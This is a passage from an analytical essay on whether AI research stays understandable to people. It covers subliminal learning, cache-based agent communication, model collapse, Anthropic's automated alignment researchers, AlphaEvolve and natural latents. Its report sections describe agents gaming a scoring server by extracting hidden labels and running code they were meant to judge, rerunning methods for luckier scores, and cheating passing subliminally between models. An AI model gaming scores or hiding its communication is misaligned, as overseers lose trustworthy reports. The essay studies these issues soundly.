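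A preference for owls is a poor test of whether models can share knowledge that people lack. The channel is foreign to people, but the preference is a familiar human concept that anyone can easily put into words. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a better test by trying to pass on a skill that no person or model could have had beforehand.

Researchers built a tiny neural network with random weights, which turned any four whole numbers into four others by an arbitrary, complicated rule. They trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples until its answers explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests. They removed every output that contained digits or words related to the task, then trained a student model from the same base model on the rest.

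The student learned nothing useful about the rule from the teacher's text alone, though it learned to answer with four numbers. It did better when the researchers also gave it the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words at each point. Its answers then explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best rule that uses only simple proportions. The student had therefore learned part of the complicated rule from material that never mentioned it, but it didn't acquire most of the teacher's skill.

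A skill that the student already had in a weak form passed through plain text more easily. The base model correctly counted the letters in a string of words 27% of the time, and the teacher did so 95% of the time. A student built on the base model reached 60% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. In a similar experiment with a weaker effect, a control student trained on the untrained model's answers did not improve. A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, also gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it learned to count letters well when the researchers taught it directly.

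These results give the fourth premise only limited support. The students acquired something no human reader could have found in the data, so models can pass things to each other without human concepts. But the transfer was partial and worked best between near-identical models. It also usually took tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A developer who wants to share a skill between two copies of the same model can copy the weights, so subliminal learning matters more as a way for unwanted traits to spread by accident. For example, Dubiński and colleagues found that students trained on number lists from a model that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model before training.

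### Sending internal states

Other researchers have built wordless channels on purpose. A language model stores lists of numbers for every piece of text it has read, called its key–value cache, and uses them as it writes. AI agents normally communicate through written messages, and the agent that reads a message builds its own cache from it. The first agent could instead send its cache.

*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes an earlier system, LatentMAS, that does this. An agent reasons for several steps by feeding its internal vectors back into itself without choosing any words. It then sends its whole cache to a second agent, which continues as though it had done the reasoning itself. This is close to the neural transfer in Chiang's story, but LatentMAS assumes both agents are copies of the same model.

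The newer system, CacheBack, takes into account what information the receiving agent needs. On a test that requires collecting facts from many documents, its accuracy was 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points higher than that of same-size agents that exchanged text. It also finished 1.3 to 8 times faster.

Different models need a translator to use each other's caches. One early translator, Cache-to-Cache, took up 956 megabytes and required both models to have read the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, reduced the translator to 13 megabytes and designed it to send a summary of the information the receiver lacks. In early experiments where the two models had read different things, exact answers were 23% more common than with text messages, and the exchange was 8.5 times faster. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that its translator beat both text and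 Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs, all within the Qwen3 family.

Some reported gains are measured against a model working alone, rather than against models exchanging text. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blends two models' caches without training a translator, and reports up to 8.6 points more accuracy than the receiving model achieves alone. A text message might have helped as much, though the cache arrives sooner. *Draft-KV* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it gets. If a cache from an unrelated question helped just as much, the gain would come from the extra computation or training, and the two models wouldn't be communicating much.

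Even when these systems work well, they resemble conversation more than education. The cache contains what an agent has read and worked out during the current task, not everything it learned in training. It doesn't change the receiver's weights, so the receiver keeps nothing once the cache is deleted. People lose a written message they could have read, though this may be reversible in some cases, since Draft-KV trains its system to reconstruct text from the messages before using them for tasks.

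Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a more ambitious proposal in a 2021 report. He argued that human language is an inefficient medium for machines and described a language that would keep some of the structure of sentences but use vectors instead of words. Machines could use it to store knowledge as well as exchange messages. A shared language would also spare developers from building a translator for every pair of models, which none of the cache systems does. Each new model would still have to learn the language from examples, as a child learns English, so whatever was hard for models to learn might drop out of it.

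### When models learn from models

That possibility applies to human language too when models are both the writers and the readers. If developers repeatedly train a new model on the previous model's text, the writing loses variety and eventually degrades, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, treat it as a transmission chain like the ones Griffiths and Kalish studied, with a language model in place of each person.

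The researchers trained a model on 50,000 passages of human text, had it write 50,000 passages of its own, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. They continued this for ten generations. Because every model started from the same weights, each had the same prior, and only the text carried anything from one generation to the next.

The text became steadily more regular. By the tenth generation, irregular English verb forms were 43% less common. Rare forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the end. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Models also lost rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who left" about twice as quickly as plain statements.

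Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31. The early rise might have come from tidying up human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial passages that were perfectly regular. The score still rose slightly before falling to 0.33. The starting material made little difference in the end, as with the Louisiana students who learned the lengths of bars.

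A reader could prevent most of the decline. In one version, a larger model tested whether it could answer questions about each passage and summarise it faithfully, and whether the passage was consistent. The researchers kept the best 70% of passages, and the score was 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% didn't help. Guo and colleagues conclude that a chain needs pressure to communicate as well as pressure to be simple, as experiments with people had suggested. They also cite work showing that collapse doesn't occur if developers add new text to the old text instead of replacing it, much as human libraries do.

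So an AI system that passes on its knowledge through text does face a transmission bottleneck. The premise that it needs no learner holds only while it can copy its own weights. Guo and colleagues deliberately discarded each generation's weights, which a company normally wouldn't do unless it was moving to a new design. Agents that share written notes also depend on what other models can learn from those notes.

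### Agents that keep having to teach

Guo and colleagues' filter rewarded text that a reader could use. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) tested a pressure closer to the one in the argument about human knowledge. They made an artificial speaker teach its language to one beginner after another.

The speaker, a small neural network, saw one of 32 objects, such as a blue star, and sent a two-symbol message. The listener, another small network, had to pick that object out of five. Neither began with a language, and both received a reward when the listener was right. In one version, the same pair trained together for 300,000 rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 rounds, so the speaker taught 50 listeners in turn.

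Both versions ended with about 97% correct guesses. Languages that had passed through many listeners were easier for a new listener to learn, and they became easier as training went on, while the language used with a single permanent listener became harder to teach. The researchers also scored how far similar objects had similar messages, where 1 is a perfectly regular code. The average was 0.59 with new listeners and 0.51 without. In the best example, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape, so a person could work out most of the code from a short list.

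This is a small but direct test of what happens when the need to teach disappears. The permanent pair communicated just as well, but their private code became harder for a newcomer to learn. The difference was modest, though, and even the speakers with new listeners usually ended up far from a perfect code. Replacing listeners abruptly also mattered. When a speaker had ten listeners at once and the researchers replaced them one at a time, the score stayed at about 0.56, perhaps because most of the listeners already knew the old code. Human societies also replace their learners gradually, but in schools a whole class starts from scratch.

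The listeners in this experiment were networks, so "easy to teach" meant easy for a network to learn. People also happen to find regular codes easy to learn. Whether people and models would also find the same things easy in mathematics or biology depends on what models learn easily there.

### Whose intuitions?

If models' priors are similar to people's, models could pass knowledge among themselves for many generations and still keep it in concepts close to human ones. There is some reason to expect similar priors, because a language model gets most of its early expectations from human writing.

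One piece of evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose models lost irregular forms, from the rarest to the most common, at rates that closely matched a published curve for how people regularise language (a fit of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But they attribute the match to a general preference for simplicity acting through a bottleneck, and say it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the human mind. If so, many kinds of learner would produce the same curve, and we can learn little from the match about whether models share other human intuitions. They also compared their models with existing results rather than running people and models through the same chain.

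The text at the end of the chain also differed from human writing. For a fixed set of English verbs, 61% of the forms in human writing were regular, compared with 87% after ten generations of models, or 71% with the filter. People need their writing to be understood, so it reflects more than their priors. A model trained on that writing may pick up features that this need produced without being under the same pressure to be understood, and then lose them when its output goes only to other models.

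These were also fairly small models that had learned mainly from human text. Training on outcomes can change the probabilities a model assigns, and AlphaZero never had human expectations about chess. Researchers could test whether such training matters by giving people and several kinds of model the same starting material, letting each group pass it along, and comparing the final versions. If outcome-trained models produced versions less like the human ones than models trained only on text did, it would mean that further training weakens the human habits in a model's prior.

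## How AI agents record and share their own research

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked as separate agents. Each copy thought of experiments and ran them in its own workspace, posted its findings on a forum for the others to read, and uploaded its code to a shared store. People could read both the posts and the code. Copies of the same model could, in principle, work together by sending each other their internal states instead.

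### Nine researchers with the same weights

The agents were doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker and often wrong. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the main test, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. A weak model with half a billion weights labelled the training examples, mistakes included. The agents had to find a way of training a strong model, with four billion weights, on those labels. They never saw the correct ones, but they could submit the strong model's answers to a remote server and get back a score called the performance gap recovered:

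recovered gap = (strong model's performance − weak teacher's) / (best possible performance − weak teacher's).

The best possible performance is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible performance is 80%, a recovered gap of 0.23 means the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and a gap of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

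The experiment's main result is a comparison between the scores of human researchers and AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and keep whichever scored best on the test questions.

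New tasks are a fairer test of the agents' methods. Their best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original test, so the researchers may not have tried the 0.97 method at that scale. Anthropic and Wen and colleagues both say that the agents tend to exploit features of the specific models and data they work with.

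The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers disqualified these entries. They had not predicted any of the tricks, though all are easy to understand after the fact, which suggests that people can recognise ideas they would not have thought of.

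### An "alien" idea in ordinary terms

Some of the agents' legitimate methods are very simple. One, which scored 0.68, trains the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak teacher is most confident about, then on all of them.

Wen and colleagues describe a few ideas as alien and give the example of Overlap Density, a method that scored 0.75. The strong model represents each example as a list of numbers. The method checks whether examples with similar lists have the same label, because a label that disagrees with its neighbours is more likely to be wrong. It also favours examples that have many close neighbours, and ones where the weak teacher is moderately unsure. It then trains the strong model on the highest-ranked half of the examples. A machine-learning researcher would know each part of the method, though the combination may be surprising, so "alien" here means unexpected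 rather than incomprehensible.

Anthropic writes of its automated researchers (AARs) that "we're still able to interpret what the AARs have done and why". Wen and colleagues add that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing the solutions would have. These are the judgements of the people who designed the experiment and had all the code. The methods would count as understood only if other researchers could read the agents' notes and use the ideas on new problems, which they didn't test.

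Both accounts warn that this may not last. Anthropic says the models' ideas could become much harder to verify, creating an "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect the same if developers reward agents only for outcomes, in which case "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training the agents to be legible. Kirchner, who worked on both projects, had earlier used such training to make solutions to school mathematics problems legible.

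### Papers written before the results

By August 2026, Anthropic's researchers were requiring written explanations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel, sharing a forum, a leaderboard and a survey of earlier research.

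Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, the reasons for it and how it differed from earlier work. The system froze the text before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way, or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to reproduce it. Chen and colleagues wanted people to be able to understand each method without rerunning it. This check addresses the kind of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues later found between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, although the checker here was also a model.

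The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, according to Anthropic. They also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the humans had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

Most of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed were variations on published techniques. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those against power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse response and makes the better one more likely. The best method against deception, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", has a simple main idea despite its forbidding name. Its training examples come in pairs that differ only in whether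 a statement is true or false, so the model has to learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. The best human proposal against deception took the same underlying approach of training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure to lie.

The agents mostly stayed close to the human literature, even though only the score counted. They had learned from human writing, and they began each project by reading more of it. In two extra runs, the researchers had an AI judge block any proposal that it didn't find surprising enough. The novelty rating of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a separate automated audit, the more novel method did worse than the ordinary one on sycophancy but much better on power-seeking. Unfamiliar methods can therefore be useful, and agents may propose more of them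 if familiar ones stop working.

The papers also described more complicated methods as the runs went on. In April, complexity had risen at first and then levelled off while scores kept improving. In August it rose for all ten problems, according to Claude Sonnet 5's ratings. Among methods from the same stage of a run, however, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The extra complexity therefore doesn't seem to have raised the scores, and readers may have to follow complications that contribute little.

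The August study also comes close to AI self-improvement, because Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same kinds of failure in a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its safety training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It contained about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, which a person could read in a working week at one example a minute. But the reader still wouldn't know exactly what the model learned from the examples, because the improvement is a change in the model's weights.

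### Discoveries that are programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produces improvements as computer programs, a form that engineers already use. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a system that keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

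One of these programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also changed a chip design. It wrote the change in the language chip designers use, and the change had to pass tests showing that the circuit still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so the system contributed slightly to its own improvement.

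The company says the data-centre program is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy because people can read the code. If the program starts assigning jobs badly, for example, an engineer can find the responsible line and change it. These are commercial reasons to keep a discovery understandable even if nobody needs to teach it to other people.

Readable code can still leave people without an explanation. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone patient enough can check it by working through the algebra. AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A computer can check the positions, but people may not be able to tell from the positions alone why so many spheres fit. As with the AI-written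 proofs, how well people understand these results depends on further work.

People also have to tell AlphaEvolve what counts as success. Google DeepMind says that it set up most of its mathematics experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of their instructions only after seeing early results. By May 2026, algorithms from the system were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

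### A learning rule that is a neural network

Another DeepMind team automated a different part of AI research, designing the rule for updating a reinforcement learning agent. Researchers normally write this rule as a set of equations, but the one that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* is a neural network, which nobody can read line by line.

This network, called the meta-network, receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first its weights were random, so the changes it produced were useless. The researchers used it to train many agents, each in its own environment, and calculated how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance. They then adjusted the meta-network to improve that performance and repeated the process many times. The finished rule could train new agents in environments that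 had not been used to discover it. A version developed on 57 Atari games matched or beat leading human-designed rules on several tests, and adding more varied environments improved the rule further.

The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The meta-network could use them for whatever helped the agents learn, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what they represented. On their project page, Oh and colleagues report that the predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be between its possible actions. The predictions concerned events a moderate distance into the future.

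That is progress towards understanding the rule, but it is still far from an equation. The analysis identifies two things the signals track, but it doesn't show how the meta-network uses them or which parts of the rule make agents learn faster. It may also have missed some signals, because people looking for meaning in a network's numbers are most likely to find things they already have names for.

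Some learned rules contain familiar ideas. In an earlier project, Oh, Hessel and colleagues found that their system had discovered a form of bootstrapping by itself (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020). Bootstrapping means improving a prediction by comparing it with a later prediction, without waiting for the final outcome, and human researchers had used it for decades. Other researchers have studied a simpler learned rule and used the findings to write a new algorithm as an ordinary formula. People can therefore learn from a rule stored in weights, but someone has to do the extra work of studying it.

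The newer rule can survive without anyone doing that work. The team published its code and weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the rule and test how well it trains agents. A physicist could copy a TEA laser in much the same way without knowing why the frame mattered, although downloading a file is far more reliable than visiting a laboratory. But an engineer who wanted to correct a fault in the rule would probably have to train the network again, because they couldn't find the faulty line as they could in AlphaEvolve's data-centre program.

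### Which research can people judge?

All of these projects depended on a score, which can show that a method works without showing why. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls work "number-go-up" when the main question is whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people can check it reliably. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people have no experiments or formal proofs available when they have to judge the work, so they can only think and argue.

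Carlsmith counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science because people could test its predictions, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough. The categories therefore don't measure how difficult or original an idea is. An AI system could likewise produce a very strange theory that people could still evaluate.

Research that aims to raise a measurable score is the easiest kind to automate, but the August study by Chen and colleagues shows that a higher score can hide worse performance elsewhere. When agents optimised a single test of whether models follow malicious instructions hidden in documents, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% and −12% on two related tests, so the model got worse on one of them. The main experiments used several tests at once to prevent this, but the models' ability to follow detailed instructions still fell for all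 ten winning methods, in five cases by roughly 10 to 12 points. The automatic check passed them because it could reliably detect only larger drops. Readers can see the pattern in the detailed results but not on the leaderboard.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process behind it. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because they know the authors' reputations and how peer review works. People usually have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do honest research. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they may need to understand more of the work itself.

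Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review the agents' records, including their chains of thought, for evidence of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

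Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can test, and hopes it will produce better ways of judging conceptual research. He is less sure how far AI assistance can extend human judgement. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if AI systems divided it into small tasks and debated the difficult points for them. Expert physicists might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. The agents' papers would then be of limited use to them, since a clear explanation helps only readers who know enough to judge it.

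### Will the agents' notes stay readable?

AI agents that do research the way Anthropic's do also have a transmission bottleneck. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its weights don't change while it works. In the August study, every attempt began with a fresh session. An agent got information about its own earlier attempts only from a memory file, and about other agents' attempts from the forum and the leaderboard. If it didn't write down a useful observation, that observation wasn't available in its next session.

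Wen and colleagues also tested three ways for agents to share notes: searching a database by keyword, using a more sophisticated search tool, and copying every note into each agent's workspace. Copying the notes worked best, because agents came across findings they wouldn't have known to look for. The researchers compare this with scientists who read widely.

The August study gives a rough estimate of what the forum contributed. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the safety gap with all their tools, compared with 17.1% when they couldn't see each other's results. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and warn that repeated runs differ by more than these two results do. In the same series, agents that lost internet access but kept the survey of earlier research closed 29.4%, though there is no obvious reason why losing the internet would have helped them. The six-point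 difference attributed to the forum may also be due to chance.

Another advantage of written notes over weights is that a model with a different design can read them. As long as companies keep replacing their models, the notes can carry findings from one model to the next, and people can read them too.

Although the agents need notes, those notes don't have to be readable by people. In Li and Bowling's experiment, two networks that talked only to each other developed a code that newcomers found harder to learn. Claude agents write for other copies of Claude, which share all their habits and might understand shorthand that would confuse a person. They also share programs, so one agent can extend another's without working out why it succeeded. The agents wrote the August papers for human readers because Chen and colleagues insisted on it. The earlier agents had no such rule, and people could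 follow their ideas anyway, probably because the model had learned to do research from human examples. Neither the rule nor the training on human examples comes from the bottleneck.

AI agents also produce far more to read. Reading the 1,601 papers from just one study of ten problems would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work, at half an hour per paper. If people read the winning papers and leave the rest to AI reviewers, the reviewers decide what people learn about.

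People's part in choosing the ideas may shrink too. After the April study, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in it. Those directions were vague, but without them the nine copies soon settled on the same few ideas and made less progress. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and found similar results. People still chose the problems, the tests and the rules, which is a larger role than Clark described.

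Finally, Wen and colleagues propose training later agents on the logs of earlier ones. They point out that the agents automatically record every failed experiment, whereas human scientists mostly publish their successes. A model trained on these logs might avoid a dead end without looking anything up, much as an experienced scientist has a feeling for which experiments will fail. People could still search the logs, but they couldn't easily tell which of the thousands of recorded failures had shaped the model's judgement.

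## Whether teachability is what kept progress human

People could follow most of what Anthropic's agents wrote, even though the agents might have managed with notes that only other copies of Claude understood. Their ideas may have stayed understandable for another reason, such as the agents having learned research from human examples. If so, something other than the need to teach may also have kept human ideas understandable.

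Progress could have "stayed human" in three senses: people could understand the concepts, people judged which ideas to keep, or the ideas served purposes that people share. Any of these can be true without the others. A cook can understand every step of an inherited recipe without having judged whether the steps are necessary, and physicists can understand a weapon that most people wish nobody had built.

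### Concepts that the world supplies

If having to teach discoveries kept human concepts understandable, it did so because ideas that other people couldn't grasp were lost. A rival explanation is that the world has a structure that any capable learner will find. People would then share most of their concepts even if they never taught each other anything.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth breaks this idea into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language; and many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but someone who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. A gear contains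 a vast number of atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle to predict what the gearbox will do.

Wentworth's clearest example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds multiplies. Soon, earlier knowledge of individual molecules no longer helps to predict the gas, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas, so it would hold equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

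Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more general result about when one mind's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

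- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the variable, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** someone who sees either part alone can work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk. Someone who knows that reading learns nothing more about how the molecules move in one chunk by studying how they move in the other.

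If Alice's variable is a natural latent, any variables Bob uses that fully explain the connection between the two parts must determine it. Such an explanation has to contain all the information the parts share, which includes Alice's variable because she can read it off from either part. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines her variable, because Bob is free to use the complete state of either part as his explanation.

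The theorem tolerates small errors. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's is at most

ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy),

where each ε measures, in bits, how far the condition falls short. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often. The bias fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, so the first error is zero. The majority in one batch nearly always matches the majority in the other, and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore settles the majority to within about 0.12 bits, where a fair coin toss would leave 1 bit.

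Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from a few examples. They conclude that a baby must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the general properties of dogs as a natural latent, and a child who has met several dogs may need only the label. Such fast learning is good evidence that language doesn't create these concepts, but it doesn't establish whether they come from the world or the human brain. The argument also applies much better to "dog" than to "derivative", which most people learn only after years of lessons.

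Even with the theorem, some limited channel is still needed. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to appear in systems that have to predict one thing from another and can't keep all the details. That limit could lie inside a single brain or neural network, so even someone who never had to explain anything to others would have a reason to think in terms of temperature instead of molecules.

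### Why the theorem says little about new discoveries

Natural latents don't always exist. Two sisters' heights are related because the sisters share genes and a childhood. This shared cause meets the mediation condition, but it fails the redundancy condition because nobody could work out those genes from one sister's height. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a different mind would explain the connection in the same terms.

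The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a bigger obstacle. An AI that discovers something new may be able to predict things people can't, and the theorem doesn't apply to those predictions until people can make them too. Even then, one set of concepts can determine another without making it easy to find. A complete record of every molecule's motion determines the temperature, but someone who had the record would still need the idea of averaging the energies to work out the temperature.

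Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents may show which variables belong in a scientific law, but don't supply the law or show how a mind should represent the variables. In an online introduction to *Natural Latents*, he and Lorell also withdrew a proof that a looser version of their conditions always leads back to the stricter one, after finding a fatal flaw in it. People and machines could therefore share every basic concept of fluid mechanics and still not share the arguments they build from those concepts. That seems close to what happened with the Navier–Stokes proof, where the parts that outsiders examined used standard tools in unfamiliar combinations.

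### Do AI models converge?

Researchers can also look for shared concepts inside AI models. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They suggested that this happens because the pictures and the text depict the same reality.

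*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers tested this by measuring whether models place similar items close together. One measure compares nearest neighbours. Researchers might give one model 1,000 pictures and another model the captions, then list the ten items that each model places closest to a given item, such as a wolf. If the two lists share six items, the overlap is 0.6. Chance alone would give about 0.01.

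In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that a picture of a wolf might go with the caption for a teapot, and measuring how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared. Different models still had the same items as neighbours, but not at the same distances. Two models might both place the wolf next to the dog and the fox but differ in which is closer, or in where they place animals relative to vehicles.

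*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a possible problem with the correction. Researchers often compare many layers of one network with many layers of another and keep the highest score. Shi and colleagues show that correcting this score can itself remove the trend towards global similarity. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, but they also think that evidence about neighbours was always too weak to establish it.

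There is less dispute that models resemble each other in some way. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for this is already overwhelming and includes similarities with the human brain, but researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the similarity may come from accidental correlations.

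This evidence has a more basic weakness for the question of teaching, because the models that researchers compare have mostly learned from human photographs and writing. People chose what to photograph, named the things in the picture and wrote the captions. If the bottleneck had filtered human concepts for thousands of years, models trained on the results would resemble each other for that reason alone. Their similarity therefore doesn't show whether the world leads every learner to the same concepts or the models all got them from human culture.

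AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned without human games. A grandmaster could still explain its bishop manoeuvre, which suggests that the rules of chess lead very different learners to some of the same ideas. However, Schut and colleagues had selected the concepts for being teachable.

People and AI models may also share concepts for familiar things without sharing them in new research. A model and a mathematician could agree about what a wolf is, for example, and still have different ideas about what matters in a 166-page proof. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how language models organise concepts, and its account works better for animals, plants and food than for events and mental activities. The paper suggests this is because people can perceive the attributes of physical things, such as shape and habitat, while abstract concepts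 depend more on the situation.

### Explanations of a size people can hold

Some facts may have no explanation that a person can grasp. Methanol freezes at −98°C, and a reader of Wentworth's 2025 update remarks that nobody can explain intuitively why it doesn't freeze at −96°C. Too many molecules affect each other at once. A computer simulation gives the right answer, and people can understand how the simulation works, so chemists write textbooks about that. Another reader thinks that rules of thumb and comparisons with other molecules could at least explain why the freezing point isn't −108°C.

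In this example, the difficulty comes before any teaching. Nobody discovered an intuitive account of those two degrees and then failed to pass it on. According to the first reader, people don't even try to draw the diagram, because it would consist of countless arrows that nobody could understand. The limits of the human mind had already done the filtering attributed to the bottleneck.

Some concepts may also come from how human minds work, and other learners might not form them from the same world. A third reader of the same update doubts that "love" or "humor" would come naturally to an AI with a different kind of mind. An AI trained on novels and jokes would certainly learn to use the words, but the reader doubts it would have needed the concepts without that training.

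But a commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, although the people in them have nearly the same brains and live in the same world. This is a problem for any strong version of either explanation, and it leaves a role for teaching. The world and the brain may limit which concepts people can have, while the people they learn from affect which of those they acquire.

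### Who decides which ideas to keep

Even when people can understand competing concepts, someone or something has to choose between them. An argument about AI forecasts has become a useful debate about how much of human progress came from passing concepts on and how much came from choosing between them.

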